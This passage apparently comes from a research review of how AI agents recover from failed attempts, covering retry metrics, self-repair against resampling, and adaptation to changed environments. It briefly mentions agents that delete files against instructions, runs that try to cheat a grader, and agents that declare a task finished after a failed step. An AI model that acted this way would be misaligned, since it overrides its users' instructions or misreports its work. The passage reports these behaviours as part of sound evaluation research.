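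### Recovery rates start from the harder tasks

Recovery@k leaves out every task that the agent solves on its first attempt. The remaining tasks are harder on average, so the recovery rate is usually lower than pass@1 even if the agent is just as likely to solve each task the second time. Suppose it solves half its tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. It succeeds on 50% of first attempts. Nine in ten of its failures are on the hard tasks, so a blind retry of the failures succeeds only 18% of the time. This drop comes from the mix of tasks being retried and is not evidence that failing made the agent perform worse.

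The name recovery@k is not standard, but researchers measure much the same thing. In Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, a coding agent got a second attempt after each failure, with the code restored to its original state and the failed patch and test output in its context. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt and 19.0% of the remainder at the second, a figure they call conditional recovery. Together these give 52.8%, since

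success within k + 1 attempts = pass@1 + (1 − pass@1) × recovery@k

The total reached 70.7% with up to eleven attempts, which implies that the agent eventually solved about half of the tasks it initially failed. Liufu and colleagues report these totals as verifier-assisted success, separately from pass@k. That label is right because the attempts are not independent and test results determine when the agent stops.

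A recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a blind retry would have worked. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that control computers, measures this with an agent that has no memory of its earlier trials. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this agent recovered 76 of 157 first-trial failures (48%) on MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks, but only 6 of 61 (10%) on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A recovery rate of 30% would therefore be poor on MiniWoB but good on WebShop.

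A low rate can also mean that the agent never tried again. *SkillHorizon* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with many separate goals, sorts failed goals into those that later pass a check, those that the agent checks again without a pass, and those that get no further check. An agent that gives up early can have the same recovery@k as a persistent one that keeps failing.

### How large are the gaps in 2026?

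Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, and a verified subset of τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. The companion website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model.

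The tracker's outcome consistency scores allow a rough estimate of the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. That gap equals the share of tasks with mixed outcomes, because those tasks count as successes under pass@5 and as failures under pass^5. Each task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes match, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, which implies that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed outcomes for the most consistent agent, and between 47% and 70% for the least consistent. Even the most consistent agent's gap is large for a business that needs the same job done correctly every time.

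An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

How much a model appears to improve can depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 percentage points across five types of business. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Pass^k improved more noticeably. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

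Some published gaps between pass@k and pass^k were probably calculated rather than measured. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) attributes a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34% to empirical testing. Those are the values the formulas give for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task, but success rates on real benchmarks are rarely that uniform.

### Rare misconduct over many runs

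The pass@k calculation also applies to unwanted events. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance in each run of deleting a file against its instructions. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one deletion is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An evaluator who repeats the test enough times will almost certainly see a deletion, so a count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

Retries within a run raise the chance of a deletion further. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing one and every run contains five attempts, the chance of at least one deletion is 4.9% per run and 99.3% over 100 runs. A deletion that follows four failed attempts may therefore be due to chance rather than a response to those failures.

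As with success rates, very different patterns can produce the same average deletion rate. The deletions might all come from one task in a hundred, on which the agent deletes the file every time. The average would still be 1%, but running all 100 tasks once would be certain to produce a deletion, and rerunning any of the other 99 would never produce one. An engineer could fix that single task, whereas a 1% risk on every task would need a general safeguard.

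Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average score.

An agent that occasionally misbehaves can still have a clean record over many runs. If its chance of misconduct is 1% per run, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without any. After 100 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%.

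## Does showing a model its failed attempt do more than asking again?

When a program fails its tests, many coding agents show the model the broken code and the error message and ask for a correction, which engineers call self-repair. Self-repair usually beats a single attempt, but blind resampling does too, so the gain may come entirely from the extra tries. To learn whether seeing the failure helped, researchers have to compare self-repair with the same number of attempts in which the model doesn't see the failure.

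### Self-repair against an equal number of fresh attempts

Olausson, Inala and colleagues made this comparison with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). A model first wrote several programs for a puzzle, and tests checked each one. For every failure, the model received the program and the error message, explained the mistake and wrote a new version. The researchers counted every program, original or repaired, and compared the success rate with that of the same number of independent attempts.

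Olausson and colleagues found that the result depended on how they divided the budget between writing new programs and repairing failed ones. On 300 problems from APPS, a set of interview and competition puzzles, repair gave GPT-4 1.05 times the success rate of resampling when it wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once. When it wrote 2 programs and repaired each up to 10 times, the ratio fell to 0.97. GPT-4's largest gain was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems. The researchers suggest that writing more programs at the start raises the chance that one is close enough to correct to repair.

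Better explanations of the failure made a bigger difference. GPT-3.5's repairs beat resampling at every budget when GPT-4 explained the mistakes, and so did Code Llama's when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained them. In a small study, explanations from human programmers raised the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. These models could therefore use information about a failure, but they were poor at working out what had gone wrong.

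In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three published agent designs with very simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Reflexion reflects on failed programs, LDB debugs them, and LATS searches among alternatives. One baseline, called retry, asked the model again at a temperature of 0, up to five times, until a program passed the example tests. This could work only because temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Another, called warming, raised the temperature after failures, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, according to *ai leaderboards appendix*, a supplement that describes the baselines.

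The best of the three designs was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether debugging and reflection help with code generation, and that these techniques might help on harder tasks than those in HumanEval.

A harness that raises the temperature after each failure would also produce a misleading log. The higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which a reader could mistake for a growing willingness to experiment.

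### Four kinds of retry on 378 tasks

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma separated the effect of seeing the old program from the effect of seeing the test results. The main experiment used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). Each model made one attempt at 378 short Python tasks at a temperature of 0. It then had up to eight retries on the tasks it had failed, at a temperature of 0.8. Every retry started with the original task, and only the text after it differed:

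- In blind resampling, Verma added nothing.
- In the placebo condition, the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- In the feedback condition, the model also saw the failing input, the expected result and the actual result.
- In the reflection condition, the model saw all of this and had to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

The placebo and real feedback both show the model its old program, so any difference in performance between them must come from the test results. The difference between the placebo and blind resampling measures the effect of putting the old program in the context.

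| Share of tasks solved | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the 1.5B model, blind resampling raised the success rate by 18.3 percentage points over a single attempt, while retrying with feedback raised it by 12.2 points. Measured by recovery@8, blind resampling solved 42% of the initially failed tasks and retrying with feedback solved 28%. Without the resampling comparison, a researcher would probably attribute the 12.2-point gain to the model learning from its errors.

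Adding test results made no statistically significant difference at any model size, with feedback scoring 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points above the placebo. Showing the model its failed program lowered scores at the two smaller sizes, where the placebo scored significantly below blind resampling, by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 points at 3B. At 7B, all four conditions scored close together, and reflection's 0.8-point lead was within the noise. The feedback quoted inputs from the same tests that decided success, so any leak of answers would have favoured the feedback condition.

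Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens. Verma's figure of 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer compares it with reflection, which used the most. Plain feedback used about twice as many tokens as resampling at 1.5B, but only 10 to 12% more at the larger sizes. Verma labels the success rates pass@1, although they count a success if any of nine checked attempts passes.

### Anchoring on the old program

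Verma attributes models' worse performance when they can see their failed program to anchoring, meaning that they stay close to that program when they should start afresh. To test this, Verma measured how similar each program was to the one before it. When the models could see their old program, 33 to 68% of retries were over 95% similar to it. Under blind resampling, 2 to 14% were that similar.

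To test whether longer prompts distract small models regardless of content, Verma added two solved programs from other tasks, a comparable amount of code. This had no significant effect, so the harm seems to come specifically from the model's own failed program. Reflection, which asks the model for a written diagnosis, weakened the anchoring. It produced about a third fewer near-identical retries than plain feedback and did at least as well as the other two conditions that showed the old program.

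The 7B model anchored about as strongly as the smaller ones, but its performance suffered little. Verma suggests that a better model's first program is a better starting point, even when it fails. The placebo penalty also appeared in an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model and in two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. Across all six configurations, it had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's first-attempt success rate.

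That correlation exaggerates the relationship, because a weaker model fails more tasks and so has more retries that can add to its penalty. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that the model initially failed removes this effect. The penalty is then 14 to 18% of the failed tasks for the four weakest configurations, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The two most capable models still have smaller penalties, but the smooth trend among the weaker ones disappears.

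Other work with very small models partly supports this. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), models also did worse than blind resampling when they saw only their failed code. Adding facts from running the code made them do as well as resampling, but no better. This suggests that test results carry useful information, but here it only made up for the harm done by showing the code. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tried putting error information into the model's weights through extra training. At a screening stage, the trained model and an untrained one each solved 8 previously failed tasks, while a model trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks solved 10. These numbers are too small for the order to mean much, but there is no sign that training on the correct errors helped.

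### Feedback from someone else's failure

A robot drops a cube, gets the message "keep holding the object after you lift it" and succeeds on the next try. The model may have learned from the drop, or it may have needed that advice from the start. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested this with mismatched feedback, or advice about a failure from a different episode.

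The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs that made a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. The researchers collected 252 failures and allowed up to five retries on each, resetting the scene every time. In most conditions the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. A rule-based labeller sorted each failure into one of 14 types and added a short prewritten instruction for that type.

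| What the retry prompt contained | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra (blind resampling) | 68.3% |
| Advice for the failure that had occurred | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| A repeat of rules already in the prompt | 61.1% |
| Advice for the failure that had occurred, plus the old program to edit | 21.4% |

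The advice beat resampling by about 17 points, and it kept most of that lead when both methods had the same token budget. But the model recovered just as often with the 627 mismatched messages, all of which described a different type of failure from the one that had just happened. This is probably because every lifting program has to grasp the cube, raise it and keep hold of it, so advice about any of these steps is useful.

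If advice about the wrong failure works as well as advice about the right one, the higher recovery rate is not evidence that the model used the correct diagnosis. The log of such a recovery would still look like replanning, because it would show a failure, a relevant diagnosis and then a success. Matching the advice to the failure could still have a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for its benefit runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points. The labels were also coarse, and a more specific message, such as one giving the exact distance by which the gripper missed, might help only in the episode it came from.

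If the advice is useful whatever went wrong, it should also help before anything has gone wrong. Aphale and Singh tested this on 700 new scenes. Including the fixed advice from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, 92.4% of these episodes succeeded, compared with 89.6% when the advice came after each failure and 73.1% with blind resampling. The new prompt also changed the general instruction for writing the program, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement.

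Recovery fell to 21.4% when the model had to edit its old program, even though it received the same kind of advice. This fits Verma's account of anchoring. But the prompt both showed the old code and asked for a revision, and Aphale and Singh did not test these changes separately.

The experiments also show that a fair test needs blind resampling as a control in addition to a placebo. In an earlier round, generic instructions about as long as the real advice recovered 29.8 points fewer failures than blind resampling. Text with no useful information can therefore make a model worse, and feedback that beats such a placebo may be no better than adding nothing.

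Specific advice can also do harm. On a task that required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, the stock advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

### When recording an error makes repetition more likely

Small agents often get stuck sending the same failed tool call again and again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, examined whether recording a failed call and its error makes the model less likely to write that call again, as developers generally assume. The study defines a quantity called corrective gain:

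G = log P(call before the failure) − log P(call after the failure)

Here P is the probability that the model writes the failed call. The first term uses the context before the attempt, and the second uses the same context with the call and its error message added. The gain is positive if seeing the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, and negative if it makes the model more likely to. If the sales agent has a 10% chance of trying to open `sales.csv` before the failure and a 40% chance afterwards, the gain is ln 0.1 − ln 0.4, or −1.39.

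The record does two things at once. It puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the call failed. Gumaan separated these by replacing the error with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked:

copying effect = log P(call after a neutral reply) − log P(call before the failure)

meaning effect = log P(call after the error) − log P(call after a neutral reply)

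−G = copying effect + meaning effect

Suppose the sales agent would repeat the call 50% of the time after a neutral reply. Copying then contributes ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and the meaning of the error contributes ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The agent responds somewhat to the error, but copying has a larger effect, so the total still favours repetition by 1.39.

Gumaan measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using simulated office tools. The gain from showing the failed attempt was negative for all six. On average, recording the failure multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made repetition slightly more likely with the office tools, perhaps because it named the tool and argument again. In a second test, on program repair, the error message made repetition slightly less likely,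 but the copying effect was far larger.

Gumaan gave the models four candidate actions: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it, though the share after the failure ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across models. With greedy decoding, three of the models repeated the failed call exactly in 27 to 43% of cases, while the other three did so in 3% or fewer.

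The starting figure of 0.06 is also lower than it would be in an ordinary run. Gumaan created the failed calls by introducing errors into correct ones, so that every model was tested on the same mistakes. Many of these were calls the model would not have generated. In an ordinary run, the model has just generated the failed call, so its probability likely starts higher and has less room to rise.

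How the record described the failure made little difference. Shortening the error message, adding a hint that named the correct argument, or telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the rate of repetition. But replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked about as well. Repetition became more likely when error messages quoted the failed call, as Python's often do.

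### Variation without reconsideration

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks. It used greedy decoding and had up to six steps per task.

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failed action | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 31% | 42% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
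| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Kept both and blocked the failed text | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the failed step | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition, which seems to contradict Verma's results, but temperature explains the difference. Gumaan's model used greedy decoding, so when the harness restored the original context, the model usually produced the same call again. Verma's retries varied because they used a temperature of 0.8. Before the main experiment, Verma had found that greedy retries returned exactly the same program each time. Clearing the context keeps the failed attempt from anchoring the next one, but the retry still needs a source of variation.

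Blocking the failed text is especially likely to produce a misleading log. The model can start writing the same call, but once it has written all but the last token, the harness sets that token's probability to zero, so the model has to end the call differently whether or not it has found a better approach.

In one task, the model had to save the result of a unit conversion. The tool rejected its call, `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`. Under the standard harness, the model sent exactly the same call five times. With the block in place, it kept the faulty part and added an extra argument made of fragments from the error messages. The calls in the log then differ, and each seems to take account of the last error, but none fixes the mistake. These are still stereotyped retries, and they vary only because of the harness.

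Across the 24 tasks, blocking reduced repetition from 31% to 8% but did not increase the number of tasks solved. Gumaan got the same 8% with a stricter count that ignored argument order, but even that count would treat a call with a useless extra argument as new. A low repetition rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is trying new approaches.

The results were different for the instruction not to repeat. It raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but the fall in repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation, and the pattern may itself be chance, since the test used only 24 tasks and one very small model.

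### Is the context contaminated, or are the tasks just hard?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a general model of the harm done by earlier failures. In it, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Any failure contaminates the context, and every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is:

P(success within K) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

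Yang's main evidence comes from a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every problem had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point shortfall to contamination and calculates that p₁, the chance that a contaminated attempt succeeds, is 0.113. If each attempt takes eight steps, a contaminated agent would be about seven times as likely to make an error at each step as an uncontaminated one.

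According to Yang, the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. But the close fit is automatic, because Yang calculated the model's one unknown, p₁, from the same 81.2% that the model is supposed to explain. Any three-attempt result between 76.1% and 100% would have given a value of p₁ that fitted just as well, including results that would show later attempts succeeding more often than the first.

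It is also unclear from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* whether the agent could see its earlier attempts when it tried again. The report says that the agent had "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue", and counts a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. It compares the procedure to developers' "iterative trials and rollbacks", which could describe either a continuing conversation or a fresh start.

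Unequal task difficulty can produce the same numbers without any contamination. For example, suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the problems, solves another 13.6% half the time, and never solves the remaining 17.1%. Its first-attempt success rate is 69.3% + 6.8% = 76.1%. Within three independent attempts, it solves seven-eighths of the middle group, which brings the total to 81.2%. Many other mixtures would give the same two percentages. Difficulty may not explain the whole shortfall, but these percentages alone cannot show contamination.

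Yang's paper also includes results from two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, which give a stronger reason for doubt. The same calculation overestimates their success within five attempts by 37.2 and 34.9 points, about twice the error for Verdent. Contamination cannot be the cause, because these agents started each attempt afresh, with no earlier attempt in their context. Yang attributes their gaps to differences in task difficulty, and there is no obvious reason to explain Verdent's smaller gap differently.

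Yang also proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps, assuming that a failed attempt lowers the chance of success on the next one. The proof can't show that this assumption is true. Verma's experiments are much better evidence of contamination, because Verma gave the same models the same failed tasks with and without the old program. Including it harmed the smaller models and did little or no harm at 7B.

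### Stronger models and longer tasks

Nearly all the 2026 experiments used models far smaller than those behind current commercial agents. The experiments come from recent preprints, and their tasks were short: a single Python function, a few tool calls or a brief robot movement. Their results should not be applied directly to a frontier model that works on a codebase for hours.

The harm from seeing a failed attempt probably shrinks as models improve. The evidence includes Verma's near-tie at 7B and Gumaan's finding that larger models in the same family copied less. A straight line through Gumaan's six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against using it as a prediction. In Aphale and Singh's cube-stacking test, a 32B model recovered 52 of 55 failures both with advice and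 with blind resampling, which left almost no room for either method to do better.

Evidence that seeing a failed attempt does less harm doesn't show that it helps. GPT-4's gains of up to 8% in 2023 do show that self-repair can beat resampling, at least when the budget is divided sensibly. The targeted repairs that Li and colleagues recorded in current agents also look much more like real use of errors than anything in the small-model experiments. But without blind retries from the same points, it is hard to say how many of those agents would have succeeded anyway.

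The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) is more favourable, calling the positive results for repairing code from execution feedback "strong". Its examples include systems that build 3D models, tune databases and choose compiler settings. The survey acknowledges that resampling, format corrections and extra computing time inflate simple comparisons. A system's success with a feedback loop shows that the loop is useful, but not how much of that success depends on the content of the feedback.

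The benefit may depend largely on whether the failure reveals anything new. The description of a short Python puzzle usually contains most of what the model needs, so a failed test adds little. But an agent in an unfamiliar system often lacks facts it can learn only by trying something. For example, a sales database might reject requests for more than 100 rows. If an agent that doesn't see its earlier errors requests 100 rows or fewer only 1% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. An agent that reads the limit in the error message can get it right on the next call.

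## When do agents change course because of what went wrong?

Some agents use the facts in an error message to choose a better method. But many read the relevant fact, sometimes mention it, and then repeat the action that just failed.

### Breaking one assumption while keeping the task solvable

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. Without warning the agent, they changed one feature of the environment that a working solution had relied on, and kept the instructions and grading the same.

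A single run can make a model look either adaptable or stuck. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background and use it to train a small model. Successful runs of the original task launched the server with `nohup`, a standard command. In the changed version, `nohup` no longer launches the server, but starting the server directly still works. In one run of the changed version, GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle, started the server without it and passed all three tests. In another, the same model kept sending launch commands that used `nohup` and failed all three tests.

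To design the changes, GPT-5.5 attempted each original task eight times and listed the assumptions behind the successful solutions, such as that a folder was writable or that a file used the usual text encoding. It then altered the environment to make one of these assumptions false. Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if the original reference solution now failed, an adapted solution passed, and GPT-5.5 solved the task at least once in eight new runs. They also required every successful run to show adaptation, and rejected tasks on which any run tried to cheat the grader.

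All of these tasks were solvable, so a failure can't be explained by the task being impossible. The changes also affected models other than GPT-5.5, since 91 to 99% of runs involved the altered component. But the researchers selected changes that broke a working solution, so the results don't show how often agents meet such obstacles in ordinary use.

Seven models attempted each task five times in the same harness. The table shows their pass@1 on 140 task pairs from the Endless Terminals set and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

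| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
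| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, but four still solved most of the changed Endless Terminals tasks. At most 2.7% of any model's successful runs never touched the altered component. This is good evidence that some agents can get past an obstacle after meeting it.

Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict this ability. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but fell more than 12 points behind both when the environment changed. More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, whereas Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort.

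### Telling the model what has changed

A model might fail a changed task because it never works out what is different, or because the task is harder even for someone who knows. To separate these, Singh and colleagues added a short note to the instructions that described the change without suggesting a fix. They then calculated how much of the lost success the note restored:

recovery fraction = (success with the note − success without it) / (original success − success without it)

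If a model falls from 90% to 60% and the note brings it back to 81%, the note recovers 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70%. Across the seven models, the note recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task, and the rest from acting on it.

The result also shows that these models can use a fact about an obstacle once someone states it. It doesn't show that they would infer the same fact from an error, because they get the note before committing to any method. Some of the benefit might come from being warned in general that something is unusual. A note about an irrelevant change would have tested this, much as Aphale and Singh's mismatched advice did for robots.

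### From seeing an error to changing the method

To find out where agents got stuck, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the record of each run on the changed Endless Terminals tasks and label the purpose of every step. A step could have several labels, and these three matter most here:

- *Diagnose* means investigating the cause of a visible failure.
- *Retry* means repeating a failed method, or a superficial variant that keeps the assumption behind it.
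- *Revise* means applying a different method that addresses the broken assumption.

In the server task, running `nohup` with different options would be a retry, and launching the server without `nohup` would be a revision. Retries in this sense are close to what earlier sections called stereotyped retries. A diagnosis followed by a revision is the closest thing to replanning that a log can show.

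GPT-5.5 also marked how far each run got in dealing with the obstacle. A run reached the "recognised" stage when the agent treated the evidence as unexpected; seeing an error wasn't enough. It reached "diagnosed" when the agent identified the changed condition, and "revised" when a new method cleared the obstacle.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised the obstacle about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and cleared it in 77.5%, while Grok diagnosed it in 55.3% and cleared it in 47.1%. So Grok's main weakness was working out what an unexpected result meant and what to do about it.

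GPT-5.5 created the obstacles, attempted the tasks and judged the records, so its blind spots could affect all three. It also saw each run's final grade while labelling. It was instructed not to infer earlier stages from the grade, but knowing the grade may still have influenced its labels.

### How often agents repeat a failed method, and for how long

Singh and colleagues measured repetition in two ways. Retry prevalence is the share of runs that contain at least one retry. Retry persistence is the chance that a retry leads straight to another:

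retry persistence = P(next step is a retry | current step is a retry)

The counts include only steps taken after evidence of the change became visible. The last two columns of the table show how often runs succeeded after a revision, with and without a prior diagnosis.

| Model | Runs with a retry | Retry persistence | Success after a diagnosed revision | Success after an undiagnosed revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
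| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 87% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% | 64% | 22% |
| Grok 4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.1% | 35% | 57% | 16% |

GPT-5.4-mini retried in fewer runs than Kimi 2.6, but was far more likely to continue once it had started. If the chance of another retry (the persistence) stays the same after each one, a series of retries lasts 1/(1 − persistence) steps on average, which is 1.1 steps for GPT-5.5 and 2 for GPT-5.4-mini. The chance that a series reaches four steps is 0.5³, or one in eight, for GPT-5.4-mini, and less than one in a thousand for GPT-5.5.

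Only about 70 of GPT-5.5's 700 runs contained a retry, so its 9% rests on few cases. The measure also covers only the next step, so an agent that alternates between running the same failing command and checking the log would have a persistence of zero.

An agent with low persistence may be giving up after a retry rather than replanning. Mistral Large 3 declared itself finished immediately after a failed or partly successful step in 31% of runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. The three weakest models also added less than one step on average when a task changed, while GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash added between 1.4 and 2.2. In this test, the weaker agents failed by stopping early as well as by repeating themselves.

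### Denied calls, disabled functions and ignored errors

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of an error message affects what agents do next. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, handled simulated customer-service requests while software checked each tool call against a set of rules before it ran. In one condition, a denial said only that the call had not run. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

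When a call was denied without a stated reason, agents often sent it again. Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or 1.9 per action. When the denial included the reason, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions, or 1.4 per action. Across all five models, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The number of actions that agents later completed properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions.

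In both conditions, the model was told that it had failed, so the difference suggests that the reason itself changed what some agents did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each task ran once per condition with random sampling, and the runs could diverge before any denial. The overall rise in task success, from 68.9% to 70.9%, could be due to chance.

The 9.1% recovery rate is low partly because many of the denied actions had no permitted alternative. Some were prohibited outright, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and many others used tools that belonged to the customer's own device. An agent that stopped after one of these denials was right to stop, but it still counts as a failure to recover.

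In the main test of *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, agents always had another way to answer the question. The benchmark has 830 questions and 4,450 functions for looking up data, and at least two separate combinations of functions can answer each question. When an agent calls the first function it needs, the benchmark can disable that function and leave the alternative working. All the models were less accurate when this happened, including the larger ones, which were more accurate overall. Agents often failed to find the alternative even when the researchers narrowed the choice of functions.

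The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current agents. The models also used greedy decoding, which makes repeated calls more likely. In another test, the researchers disabled every route and returned clear error messages. Some models recognised that no solution remained, while others kept going until they ran out of turns.

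In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in over 1.5 million lines of logs from research agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 70 cases, an agent called a tool by the wrong name, such as `final_answer` instead of `final_answer_tool`, and did not correct itself even though the error message listed the valid names. When the environment blocked a software library and listed the permitted ones, some agents tried another forbidden library, which looks like a change of method but ignores the list they were given.

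In 310 cases, an agent reached the maximum number of steps, often after repeatedly sending the same parameters. When a web page was dead or blocked, the agents rarely looked for an archived copy. These counts show that the problem recurs, but they can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many errors the agents handled well.

### When is it reasonable to repeat, repair, rebuild or stop?

Repeating a failed action is sensible if the fault may be temporary. Suppose the sales agent's database doesn't respond, and there is an even chance that the fault is temporary. If it is, each new request has a 40% chance of success, so the first retry works with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Each further failure makes a permanent fault more likely. After three failed retries, the chance that the fault is temporary has fallen to 18%, and the next request has only a 7% chance of success. It is therefore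 reasonable to retry a couple of times, but not many more. If the first error had been "permission denied", even one identical retry would probably be a waste.

This reasoning helps explain the repeated calls in *LEANGUARD*. If an agent is told only that a call did not run, the cause could be a temporary fault, but a stated rule excludes that possibility.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a mathematical account of what to do when part of a plan no longer works. The agent can repair the damaged part, build a new plan from scratch, or stop. Tewari calls only the second of these replanning, but a repair that depends on what the failure revealed is also replanning in the broader sense used so far. The three options have these values:

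repair = V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

rebuild = V − c_P − σD_P

stop = W

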